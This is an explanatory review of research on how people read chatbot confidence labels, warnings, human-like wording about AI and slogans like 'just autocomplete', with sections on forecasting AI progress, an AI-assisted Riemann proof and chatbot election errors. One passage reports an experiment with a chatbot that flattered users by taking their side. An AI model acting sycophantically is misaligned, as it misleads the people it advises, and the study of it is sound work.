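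For *When Should I Trust This?*, Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "85% confident". Some took the number as the chance that the answer was right, others as the share of the answer that was right or that came from the source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had already double-checked, "so I wouldn't need to do that". Several changed their interpretation during the interview. Even a well-calibrated number can therefore mislead people unless the chatbot explains what it means.

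Warren and colleagues then showed 5,151 American users of AI a screenshot of one chatbot answer about a houseplant, a physics problem or a blood-pressure drug. People who saw a sign of high confidence rated the answer's accuracy at 3.77 out of 5, and those who saw a sign of low confidence rated it at 3.62. The difference was tiny for labels as far apart as 85% and 30%. The wording in Steyvers and colleagues' experiment had a much larger effect, perhaps because their participants judged 40 answers and could compare confident answers with uncertain ones. That wording also appeared in the first sentence, whereas most labels in the screenshots were below the answer.

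### The notice that never changes

Most chatbots already carry a warning. ChatGPT's reads "ChatGPT can make mistakes. Check important info." An earlier version warned of inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023) describes that version as one line of small type at the bottom of every chat, and predicts that many users will dismiss such notices as boilerplate, but does not test this.

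A fixed notice is always true and needs no estimate of confidence, so it can't be miscalibrated. But it appears under right and wrong answers alike, so it can't help users tell them apart or decide which ones to check. Most users also already know that chatbots make mistakes. In a survey of 1,000 American users, Warren and colleagues found that 81% had noticed false or inaccurate answers in the previous month. 95% said they checked some answers but not all, and only 14 people said they always checked.

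The best evidence for a fixed notice comes from Bo, Wan and Anderson's *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). They asked 400 people two law-school logic questions and two questions about how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in a jar. Participants answered each question, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For some, every piece of advice ended with a reminder to verify it. Others saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted.

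On the logic questions, people who saw the reminder were better at following good advice and ignoring bad advice than people who saw the advice alone. The highlighting did not clearly help with this, and neither method clearly helped on the jar questions. The researchers compared several kinds of advice on several measures, so one favourable result could be luck. The reminder was also easier to notice than ChatGPT's small print, because it was part of the answer, and nobody saw it more than four times. Bo and colleagues warn that people may learn to ignore it, as they do with repeated false alarms.

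People do not reliably report whether they noticed a warning. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), 98% of participants who had seen a label identifying the chatbot as AI said afterwards that they remembered one, but so did 29% of those who had seen no label. *The Transparency Trap* (Todkar, 2026) asked 52 people how much a disclaimer had influenced their opinion of a text. The average rating was between 3.2 and 3.4 out of 5, depending on where the disclaimer appeared, and 3.1 when there was no disclaimer. Todkar concludes that users stop seeing such warnings, which may be true, but the study did not measure where participants looked.

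People can also notice a warning, believe it and still follow the advice. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people discussed a real personal dilemma with a chatbot that tended to take their side. A banner stayed in view above the conversation throughout. A banner that only identified the chatbot as AI did not measurably change what people thought of it. Banners that warned of its flattery made it seem less objective, but had little effect on how much its advice swayed people. This finding may not apply to warnings about factual errors, because users can check a factual answer.

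It is still unclear how people respond to the notice after a year of daily use. Records of real conversations could help, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) points out that they contain what users typed next and little evidence of what users believed or decided.

### Right answers that people reject

A warning that makes people more suspicious can also lead them to reject good answers. Two of the experiments measured both effects.

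| Study | What people saw | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Villavicencio and colleagues, medical questions | Answer alone | 83% | 52% |
| | One score for the whole answer | 77% | 55% |
| | A score for each step | 82% | 52% |
| | Doubtful words shaded | 89% | 57% |
| Bo and colleagues, logic questions | Answer alone | 66% | 56% |
| | Reminder to verify | 71% | 44% |
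| | Doubtful words highlighted | 52% | 38% |

The two studies are not directly comparable, because Bo and colleagues counted only cases where the advice differed from a participant's first answer. Many of the differences within each study could also be due to chance. But marking doubtful words seems to have made the medical participants more trusting and Bo and colleagues' participants more suspicious. Bo and colleagues' participants had already worked out their own answers and could fall back on them. The medical participants had not, and may have assumed the unmarked words were reliable.

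Users would be wrong to treat the probability of a word as the probability that a statement is true. A model may assign a low probability to "large" in a true sentence because "big" would fit as well, and it may assign a high probability to a false date.

General expressions of doubt do more good than harm only if the chatbot is wrong often enough. Kim and colleagues compared answers with and without doubt within each group. When the AI was wrong, "It's not clear, but" raised the share of people who answered correctly from 32.8% to 48.0%, but when the AI was right, it lowered the share from 94.8% to 83.1%. Half the AI's answers in the experiment were wrong, so the gain slightly outweighed the loss.

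If only 10 answers in 100 were wrong and the chatbot put the phrase on all 100, the same reactions would prevent about 1.5 mistakes (10 × 0.152) and cause about 10.5 (90 × 0.117). "I'm not sure, but" led to a smaller loss on right answers, though it would still cause more mistakes than it prevented. These are rough estimates, and the comparison between groups showed no loss on right answers. Still, expressions of doubt should become more harmful as chatbots improve, unless developers put them only on the answers most likely to be wrong. That requires good discrimination between right and wrong answers. A phrase of doubt on every medical answer is more prominent than the fixed notice but, like the notice, doesn't show users which answers are likely to be wrong.

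Another reason for companies to express doubt sparingly is that users don't like it. People who saw "I'm not sure, but" were less keen to use the system again (2.91 out of 5, compared with 3.25 for those who saw no expression of doubt). Bo and colleagues' participants rated highlighted advice as less accurate and less helpful. Microsoft, which employed most of Kim's co-authors, recommends first-person expressions of doubt in its design guidance, but tells developers to test them with their own users because they can backfire.

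A company also loses some trust when its chatbot makes confident mistakes. After Warren and colleagues revealed whether the answer in the screenshot was right, trust fell by an average of 0.57 points among people who had seen a sign of high confidence and 0.41 among those who had seen a sign of low confidence. One interviewee said that a confident wrong answer would make him "very mad" and that he would probably stop using AI. But a company loses this trust only when users discover the mistake, and the participants in the experiment learned of it because the researchers told them.

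## Experiments on human-like wording and conversation

Phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" affect how people take a single answer. Many critics want a wider change in how everyone talks about AI. They ask journalists and companies to stop writing that AI "thinks", "understands" or "decides", and to stop illustrating it with glowing brains and white robots. They object to *anthropomorphism*, attributing human qualities such as understanding, feeling or intention to something that is not human.

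### The case against human-like words and pictures

Computer scientists have long criticized one another for describing programs in human terms. In 1976 Drew McDermott warned that a researcher who names the main loop of his program "UNDERSTAND" may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". McDermott suggested that the researcher call it "G0034" instead and see whether he can convince anyone that G0034 understands something. Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, quote this warning and apply it to the media and to companies selling AI. They object to verbs of thinking, to sentences that present the program as the actor ("ChatGPT helps the students"), and to verbs of conversation such as "told" and "lied". They would prefer writers to explain who uses a program and for what.

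Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, see misplaced trust as one danger. For example, someone who sees that a program is good at finding patterns in data might assume that it is equally good at ethical judgements.

The other danger is that human-like wording can obscure who is to blame. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* points out that responsibility looks vaguer when we write that a system "decided" something than when we write that a company configured, tested and released a model with known limitations. Making Science Public's *Metaphors for AI* describes a similar argument from radiology, that calling a program an "ally" rather than a tool lets responsibility shift away from the doctor. Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026), in *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, see such language as an extension of the ELIZA effect,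 and say it helps AI companies distance themselves from the harm their products cause. They suggest writing that a chatbot "produced inconsistent outputs" rather than that it changed its mind.

The Associated Press has adopted part of this advice. Meir reports in *AI guidance, terms added to AP Stylebook* that in August 2023 the AP told journalists to avoid language that gives AI human characteristics, and not to call it "he" or "she". The industry's own vocabulary makes this difficult. Roush (2026) reports in *AP Stylebook expands artificial intelligence entry* that the latest edition has an entry for "AI agent", and that the AP advises journalists who use the term to explain what the technology is for.

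Dihal and Duarte (2023), in *Better Images of AI*, give similar advice about pictures, based on discussions with more than 100 experts. They advise against brains, white robots, falling columns of computer code and robot versions of Michelangelo's *Creation of Adam*. They write that the touching hands make AI seem "mystical and unknowable", and that the code can make it look like a wall of incomprehensible symbols. They want pictures that show what the technology can really do, and the people who work with it. Another of their reasons, that AI technologies are highly specialised, is out of date, because a chatbot can write poems, legal letters and computer code.

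Robots may also be less common in the press than critics suppose. *More than humanoid robots and cyborgs?* (Leidecker-Sandmann, Lüders and colleagues, 2025) examined 818 pictures from six German newspapers and magazines, published in 2019 and in the year after ChatGPT's release, and found that they mostly showed people. It cites an earlier automated analysis in which robots were the most common image in articles from the website AI Topics. The difference may be due to the outlets studied. In the Reuters Institute's *What's wrong with the robots?*, the researcher Maggie Mustaklem says that journalists mostly use stock photographs, and that stock libraries offer little besides blue brains and robots. Large national newspapers can more easily take their own pictures.

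Dihal and Duarte based their advice on experts' opinions of these pictures rather than on a test of what readers believe after seeing them. Researchers have tested the advice about wording more directly.

### Changing only the words

Inie and colleagues wrote short pitches for eight pairs of imaginary products, such as two drones or two shopping assistants. Each product had a human-like pitch and a plain one. For every pair, the 954 participants read the human-like pitch for one product and the plain pitch for the other, then chose the product they would trust more or the one they thought would give better output. Overall, they were no more likely to choose the product with the human-like pitch.

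Individual results varied around this average. In the first round, 74% of people trusted a product called re-Commender over its rival when re-Commender had the human-like pitch, and 58% trusted it when the rival had that pitch. With so many products and kinds of wording, one or two such gaps could be due to chance.

For *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) collected 900 responses between January and May 2026 from Americans recruited online. They kept the 815 from people who scored well enough on a reading test. Of these people, 718 read seven or eight pages of neutral articles about either language models or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest films and products. The researchers had edited the articles into two versions with the same content.

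| Human-like version | Plain version |
|---|---|
| Models "behave in ways that established mathematical theories say they shouldn't" | Models "exhibit patterns that challenge established mathematical theories" |
| Nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do" | Nobody fully understands "the mechanisms behind them" |
| Recommender systems are "smart engines which make predictions" | They are "complex sets of algorithms that companies use to make predictions" |

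Participants answered questions before and after reading. They ranked the user, the developer and the AI system itself by responsibility for harms such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. They also gave their views on whether people might lose control of AI, whether it would match doctors and teachers in 10 to 20 years, how well safety testing works, and whether AI is good for society. The researchers measured the effect of the wording by subtracting the average change in answers among readers of the plain version from the average change among readers of the human-like version.

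They assessed the results with *Bayes factors*, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the data. A factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the data are five times as likely if the wording makes no difference as if it does. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that any effect is negligible. With the two technologies combined, the data favoured no effect on 12 of the 13 measures and were inconclusive on the other. For language models alone, they favoured no effect on seven measures and were inconclusive on five. The remaining measure, which asked whether AI will match teachers, gave weak evidence of an effect, but one such result among 13 measures is unsurprising.

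These results count most against the argument about blame. The plain text on recommendation systems described companies as predicting and influencing what people buy, much as the critics recommend. Its readers still did not hold developers more responsible than readers of the other version did.

The experiment is a weaker test of whether human-like words make readers believe AI has a mind, because it included no questions about that. Bender and Inie might also find the plain version too human-like, since it kept the terms "AI" and "deep learning". Both versions included the statement that nobody fully understands language models, so neither corrected the belief that AI is mysterious.

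Plain wording may also be harder to follow. Of the 200 people who read the plain text about language models, 38 failed the reading test, compared with 25 of the 200 who read the human-like version. This difference could be due to chance, and there was almost none for recommendation systems. Still, writers should check that their replacements for "think" are clear.

The other 97 participants read articles about catastrophic risks from AI, including a warning that it might soon rival the power of nuclear weapons. After this single reading session, they thought AI was worse for society than they had before, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a change. They also had less confidence in safety testing, though some of the drop may be because the questions about testing differed before and after the reading. Even these articles did not change how much responsibility participants assigned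 to users and developers.

Hou and colleagues warn that human-like language might still have an effect that is too small for their sample to detect, or one that builds gradually with repeated exposure. A small effect could matter if it reached millions of readers. The rise in human-like metaphors for AI between 2023 and 2024 would fit a gradual effect, but people were also getting used to chatbots that talk like people during that period, which could also explain the rise.

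### Introducing a chatbot as a companion

In experiments by Chen and colleagues, a video presenting language models as companions raised people's ratings of the models' cognitive capacities (5.00 out of 7, compared with 4.47 among everyone else) and emotional capacities (2.15, compared with 1.62). Almost nobody in any group thought the models had bodily capacities. The overall difference remained when the researchers left out the five capacities the video mentioned, and it appeared again in the second experiment.

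People who had seen the companion video trusted the models' output less than people who had seen the models presented as tools (4.31 against 4.77), although critics expect people who see a mind in a program to trust it more. In the second experiment, all the groups agreed with the chatbot's answers about equally often, between 74% and 77% of the time. Someone who hears that a chatbot makes a good companion may reasonably conclude that it is pleasant to talk to, but that is little reason to think its answers are accurate.

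The companion video also differed in more than vocabulary. It had its own section on what language models are, which made claims that the other videos did not. Its effect therefore does not show that the word "think" would have the same effect in an otherwise unchanged article.

### When the chatbot does the talking

In *Chat but Verify*, Liao and Sundar varied how conversational a chatbot was. They told 477 participants that the study was testing a new health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a list and received false information in either a more or a less conversational style. For example, the chatbot said that ginger can be more effective than chemotherapy against cancer. Participants found the false information more credible when the style was more conversational.

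Liao and Sundar explain this by what they call the negative machine heuristic, the assumption that machines are mechanical, cannot make subjective judgements and cannot detect emotions. The conversational style seems to have made people less likely to think of machines this way. However, in an earlier conference abstract about the experiment, they credited a feeling of social presence, as if somebody were there, so the effect is better established than its cause.

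Because the chatbot gave only false information, the experiment cannot show whether a conversational style makes people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones or more trusting of both. A style that makes people more trusting would help a patient who tends to dismiss sound advice.

The researchers also gave some participants a way to check the answer. One group saw only a small warning icon, a second could click a button to check whether evidence supported the answer, a third had to click it before continuing, and a fourth had none of these features. McVerry (2026) reports in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* that the icon alone did not help, much like the fixed notices on real chatbots. Nearly half of the people who could choose to check did so. Trust fell only among people who clicked.

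People who chose to click may have been more suspicious from the start, so the required button gives better evidence, since everyone in that group had to use it. A useful checking tool must also reassure people when an answer is right, which this experiment could not test. In the conference abstract, Liao and Sundar reported that checking also weakened a "Magical AI heuristic". This finding is one of the few hints that a user's actions can make AI seem less magical, but it deserves less weight because they left it out of the later abstract.

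### Why the results differ

Describing a program in an article may affect people less than introducing it to them or letting it talk to them. Readers can take "the model thinks" as shorthand, as they do when a driver says the car doesn't want to start. A fluent reply to their own question is more persuasive because they experience it themselves. About half of American adults had used a chatbot by 2026, and an article's choice of verbs may add little to the impression they already had.

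Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger (2026), in *Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication*, studied both situations. In an experiment with articles and 862 participants, machine-like wording increased trust in AI, the opposite of what critics would predict. In an interactive experiment with 868 participants, human-like cues gave people a stronger sense of social presence and connection, which in turn led to somewhat better evaluations. These results fit the idea that the setting matters. But the estimates of indirect gains in the second experiment have the same weakness as those for awe, since people may feel connected to a program because they already like it.

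Another possibility is that people respond to claims more than to words. The articles on catastrophic risks and the companion video made new claims, while the two versions of Hou and colleagues' neutral articles had the same content. The name Autopilot also fits this explanation, because it suggested what the car would do and so changed what drivers thought was safe. If so, an editor should worry less about the verb "understands" than about repeating a company's exaggerations. The Associated Press also advises journalists to beware of far-fetched claims from developers and to report how well a tool performs, which would then help more than avoiding human-like verbs. The explanation fits Liao and Sundar's result less well, because they varied the chatbot's style.

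The studies also asked different questions, so human-like articles might have raised ratings of mental capacities if their readers had been asked Chen and colleagues' questions. A single experiment could test these possibilities by asking everyone the same questions. Researchers would randomly assign people a human-like or a plain article, then a companion or a tool video, then a chatty or a terse chatbot that gives both right and wrong answers. They would measure what people believed about the chatbot's mind, which answers they accepted and how many they checked. If the setting matters most, the chatbot's style should have the largest effect on all three measures. If articles affect only beliefs about minds, they should change ratings of mental capacities but not which answers people accept. Adding a version of the companion video that makes the same claims in plain language would separate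 the effect of the claims from the effect of the wording.

Hou and colleagues have published their data, including how familiar participants were with AI, so anyone could check whether wording matters more to people with little experience of AI. Testing the effect of repeated exposure would require a longer study. Volunteers could install software that edits the news they read online, replacing human-like phrases about AI for a randomly chosen half of them over six months. If repeated exposure matters, the difference between the two groups' beliefs should grow during the study.

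## "Just autocomplete": corrections that understate AI

Some critics of human-like wording instead call chatbots "stochastic parrots" or "just autocomplete". These are *deflationary slogans*, short phrases that present AI as less than it seems. Like the older reply that a computer only does what it is told, they contain some truth but can lead people to false conclusions. Several began as arguments with a limited scope, but other people repeated them without the limits.

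### What the slogans first meant

The linguist Emily Bender, the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and two colleagues introduced the phrase "stochastic parrots" ("stochastic" means governed by chance) in a 2021 paper. They warned about the dangers of ever larger language models, including their financial cost, their energy use and the biases they pick up from their training text. Part of their argument was that a model strings words together by probability, "without any reference to meaning". Lin says the phrase was shorthand for the whole critique. Gyges argues in *Polly Wants a Better Argument* that the paper should have been two, one raising valid ethical concerns and the other making a claim about parrots that is irrelevant or wrong.

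People now use "stochastic parrot" to make several different claims. *Hunting Undead Stochastic Parrots*, a post on LessWrong, lists seven, including that language models cannot reason, that they cannot genuinely update their beliefs, and that they lack some ingredient that no computation could supply. Its table marks the claim about beliefs as dead and the claim about a missing ingredient as "unkillable", presumably because no experiment could count against it. Two people arguing about whether chatbots are parrots may therefore be arguing about different claims.

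Researchers trained a small model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, and found that its internal numbers represented the state of the board. When they altered that representation, the model's predictions changed to match the altered board. A program that learns only by predicting tokens can therefore come to represent what the tokens are about. Othello has 64 squares and exact rules, though, so the experiment doesn't show how well a chatbot represents something like a marriage.

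Defenders of the metaphor can make the weaker claim that language models lack human-like understanding. *In defense of stochastic parrots* argues that parrots learn to mimic speech but do not understand words "the way that we humans do". Lin agrees that language models lack this kind of understanding. But a program can be very good at a task without it, so the weaker claim gives no reason to dismiss what chatbots can do.

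The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang called ChatGPT "a blurry JPEG of the web" in *The New Yorker* in 2023. A JPEG file saves space by discarding some of a picture's detail, and the software that displays it fills the gaps with something plausible. The comparison helps explain fabrications, since a model's weights cannot hold all its training text, and the model may replace a missing date with a different, plausible one. Lin also describes the weights as a lossy compression of the training data. As a slogan, however, the phrase suggests that a chatbot can only return a worse copy of something already online.

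"Autocomplete" describes only the first stage of training. Developers also train models on instructions and feedback, as the journalist Kelsey Piper points out in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*. She calls the idea that AI only parrots or predicts words "highbrow misinformation", Joseph Heath's term for claims about climate change that circulate among well-informed readers and mislead even though they are rarely strictly false. Her commenters replied that the further training only adds layers to a machine that still predicts the next token.

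The blogger Scott Alexander answers these commenters in Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*. He argues that people are predictors in the same sense that AI is, because they predict what they will sense next. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had made the same point in December 2022, when he tweeted "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Whether brains work this way is disputed, but Alexander's reply doesn't depend on it, because the task that shaped a system doesn't show what the system can now do.

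### Lin's four distinctions

Lin traces such mistakes to four distinctions that people overlook:

- The task a model trained on is different from the product a company builds around the model.
- The probabilities a model has learned are different from the particular words that the software picks.
- Information can be in the weights, in the text of the current conversation, or in storage outside the model.
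- Being able to do a task is different from having beliefs and intentions of one's own.

He uses them to sort six misconceptions. Two of these are pairs of opposite mistakes.

| Misconception | What is true in it | A better question |
|---|---|---|
| It is just autocomplete | Training starts with predicting the next token | What changes when the model has tools? |
| It is the average of the internet | Training favours common patterns | What changes with other prompts and settings? |
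| It only repeats its training text | It sometimes reproduces passages | Is this particular output a copy? |
| It remembers everything about me, or nothing | The weights stay fixed, but products may store notes | Where does this product keep information? |
| Its later training is a removable filter | Some products also have separate filters | What changes without the later training? |
| It thinks like a person, or understands nothing | It does many tasks without a human-like mind | Which tasks does it do reliably? |

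The second misconception is that a chatbot gives the average of the internet. Training does reward a model for giving high probabilities to common continuations. Suppose that after "The sea was" a model gives 60% to "calm", 30% to "grey" and 10% to "patient". These words have no average, so the software must pick one. A setting called *temperature*, T, controls how strongly it favours the most likely word. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. At a temperature of 0.5, "calm" rises to 78% and "patient" falls to 2%. At a temperature of 2, "calm" falls to 47% and "patient" rises to 19%.

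People who confuse the probabilities a model learns with the words chosen from them conclude that bland writing is mathematically inevitable. Lin blames it mainly on companies' choices, such as low temperature settings and training that favours generic phrasing. Software can also have a model make many attempts and keep those that score best on a fixed test. A system called AlphaEvolve did this for 67 mathematical problems, matching the best known solution to most of them and improving on several. Lin therefore thinks it is better to ask how the output changes when someone changes the prompt or the settings.

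Even so, the misconception describes something users see. Lin cites a study in which people who had a model's help wrote stories that were individually more creative but more alike. Few users of an ordinary chatbot change its temperature, so they encounter this sameness even if it isn't mathematically inevitable.

The fourth distinction is the least certain. Lin asserts that language models have no human-like understanding or unified beliefs, but says in his conclusion that his framework does not settle whether they genuinely understand or have agency. The advice to ask which tasks a system does reliably is sound whether or not they do.

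### What AI could not do

Slogans that play down AI often come with a list of things it cannot do. *AI Myths Debunked* (Galanos, Bennett and colleagues, 2023) says that AI programs are "very specialised" and fail in new contexts, and that AI "isn't equipped to outsmart human ingenuity". The claim about specialisation was already doubtful at the time, because the same chatbot could write a sonnet and a computer program. Some of the other warnings are still valid, including that companies stage robot videos and that AI needs a great deal of electricity.

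Mathematics has provided the clearest evidence against the claim about ingenuity. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann proposed in 1859, tightly limits how far the number of primes below any point can differ from a standard estimate. MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and that he credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

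The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check each logical step. Yates (2026) explains in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that this checking is a much stricter test than asking another chatbot whether an argument looks convincing. People still have to confirm that the statement in the code is the one mathematicians mean. Two organisations that support Lean and its mathematical library endorsed the proof the next day.

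This proof comes close to fitting one half of the magic-box view, because mathematicians know that the hypothesis is true without yet knowing why. Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*). But mathematicians don't have to trust Claude, because anyone with a powerful enough computer can check the code. AI proofs don't have to be unreadable, either. In October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had unpacked an AI proof of a weaker version of the hypothesis.

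Other claims of inability are too vague for any proof to refute. Lin found that in April 2026 the publisher SAGE and the Association for Psychological Science were telling authors that language models are "unable to replicate human creative and critical thinking". A defender could say that Claude's suggestion to Alpöge was not *human* creativity, but on that reading the claim doesn't help an author decide whether to trust a model's criticism of her statistics.

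### Forecasters who expected too little

Sceptics were not the only people who expected too little of AI. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts underestimated it less, and leaders of AI companies were mostly a little too optimistic.

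| Measure | Forecast for the end of 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

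Todd's own forecasts were higher than most people's on both tests. The largest error came from a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would not solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as the Riemann hypothesis or another Millennium Prize Problem, until about 2054. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, was among the few to predict rapid progress in mathematics, and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy".

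Todd thinks he went wrong partly by misreading test scores. When progress is steady on a logarithmic scale, a rise from 2% to 4% is as large as one from 10% to 20%, because both double the score. Someone who sees a program go from 2% to 4% and expects another two points next time will guess far too low.

Todd's review mostly covers test scores and revenue, and he chose which forecasts to include. It also can't show that slogans caused the mistakes, since superforecasters probably rely on more than slogans. Some cautious forecasts were right. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now.

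### Wrong answers about voting

In the month before the Riemann proof, chatbots were giving voters wrong information. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports on a test, run before the US midterm elections, of seven AI services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot and Google's AI summaries. The testers sent the services common searches, copied word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions. In an October sample, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained an inaccurate or outdated fact, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example by causing them to miss a deadline.

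Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, a story for the American broadcaster NPR, reports that chatbots were also recommending candidates, which raised concerns that they could influence how people vote. Wilkins (2026), in *ChatGPT Is Giving Voters Ludicrous Misinformation Right as the Midterms Hit*, reports that a separate review of 3,000 AI-written voter guides found error rates of up to 48% for basic information.

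Claude could help prove the Riemann hypothesis and yet get a registration deadline wrong partly because its answers are checked differently in the two cases. A mathematician can have a model try an idea repeatedly, with Lean rejecting every faulty step, while a voter usually asks once and reads the first answer. Lin notes that repeated search works best when software can score each attempt against explicit criteria, and the voter's chatbot has no equivalent of Lean. Election rules also differ between states and change between elections, so a web page that was right in 2024 may be wrong now. The mathematician and the voter may also have used different versions of Claude with different tools.

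### Why one success misleads

Euronews' headline *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time* (2026) would give many readers the impression that AI can now be trusted with anything easier. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied this kind of inference in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* and suggest that people judge a language model much as they judge a person's expertise. Someone who can answer questions about college physics can nearly always do simple sums because people learn the sums first, but a language model doesn't learn in that order.

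Participants estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how it had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The researchers collected 18,972 of these judgements, using questions from 79 sets that ranged from law to logic puzzles. People did not revise their estimates for most randomly chosen pairs of questions, so the researchers trained a small language model to find pairs for which they would.

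Some of these changes in confidence were mistaken. People who saw the model Llama 2 answer a question about saving and spending became more confident that it could do a sum with brackets, which it got wrong. Seeing it answer a question about Hume's moral philosophy made people more confident that it could tell which of two acts was clearly wrong, and it failed at that too.

Vafa and colleagues show that a more capable program can therefore lead to worse results. In a version of their example, a user has 100 questions each in arithmetic, single-variable calculus and multivariable calculus. Program A can do only arithmetic. The user notices this, gives it only the arithmetic questions, and gets 100 right answers. Program B can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. The user sees it solve a multivariable problem, assumes it can do the easier ones too, and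 gives it all 300 questions. It gets 200 right and 100 wrong. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the two programs are equally useful (200 − 100 = 100). If a wrong answer does twice as much harm, Program B has no net benefit (200 − 2 × 100 = 0).

The researchers scored how well eight models fitted people's expectations, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 came first, with 0.569, when right and wrong answers counted equally. It came last, with 0.379, when the scoring assumed a cautious user, who relies on a model only if at least 99% sure of its answer, but the difference was small, as the other seven scored between 0.381 and 0.392. These scores also used the small model's predictions of what people would believe, and all the models are now old. No one in the study judged a human expert, so the comparison with people is only an analogy.

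The same habit can make people underrate AI. The small model predicted that people would revise their estimates 46% of the time after seeing a wrong answer, but only 32% after a right one. For example, an error on a basic question about colour was likely to make people doubt that a model could do advanced chemistry, while a right answer barely affected their view. One silly mistake that spreads online could therefore do a lot to convince people that chatbots are just autocomplete.

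### Judging AI by what people use it for

In their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the word "AI" covers technologies with little in common, so it is better to judge each type of application separately than to trust or distrust them all. They see generative AI as flawed but useful. They are much harsher about *predictive AI*, which companies and governments use to forecast whether a person will, for example, commit a crime or succeed in a job.

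The best evidence for their view of predictive AI comes from a research competition whose results appeared in 2020. Sociologists gave 160 teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 families and asked them to predict outcomes such as a child's school grades at 15. The best entries predicted these outcomes only slightly better than a simple formula that used four facts. A teenager's grades may depend on events such as an illness or the arrival of a new teacher, which no program could find in earlier records.

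This is a better guide than "just autocomplete" because it gives a reason for the limit. But the limits Narayanan and Kapoor describe may also become outdated. The competition used survey answers and the methods of its time, and a program with richer records might do better. The poor results therefore don't show how much of the failure is permanent. In their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor also made the risky prediction that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. Given the record of the past two years, that limit needs a recent test before anyone treats it as settled.

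In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) explain that they now write less about AI's present-day effects and more about its medium-term future. They warn that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable, and that disappointment with one new model is a poor reason to accept their view. Since that view is largely about how slowly institutions take up new technology, AI's rapid progress in mathematics does not refute it.

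### How to state what AI can do

Slogans and lists of failures go wrong because they leave out the details that decide whether a claim is true. A useful statement names the system, its tools, the task, the error rate and the date. The voting test can supply one:

In October 2026, seven AI services that cite web pages, including ChatGPT and Claude, gave inaccurate or outdated answers to about 14% of common questions about how to vote in the US midterm elections.

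This can help someone decide whether to look up a deadline, and someone reading it in 2028 can see that it is old. It would be better if it included the version of each model and a separate figure for each service, since the rates ranged from well under 14% to about a third. It also applies only to questions like those in the test, and short Google searches may produce different answers from the longer questions people type to a chatbot.

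The Riemann proof needs a different kind of statement, because a single success has no error rate. One could say that in November 2026 a professional mathematician and Claude produced a proof of the hypothesis, and a computer checked every step. This credits the achievement fully and also mentions the mathematician and the checking software, which a person asking a chatbot about a registration deadline does not have.

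## Teaching the public: Finland's online course and Europe's AI literacy rule

Some governments and universities have tried to teach the public about AI directly. The best-known attempt is Elements of AI, a free online course that the University of Helsinki and the Finnish technology company Reaktor opened in May 2018. The University of Helsinki's *Finland is challenging the entire world to understand AI* gives the first goal as educating 1% of Finns, or about 54,000 people. According to the course's website, its makers want to "demystify AI" and help people feel "empowered, not threatened".

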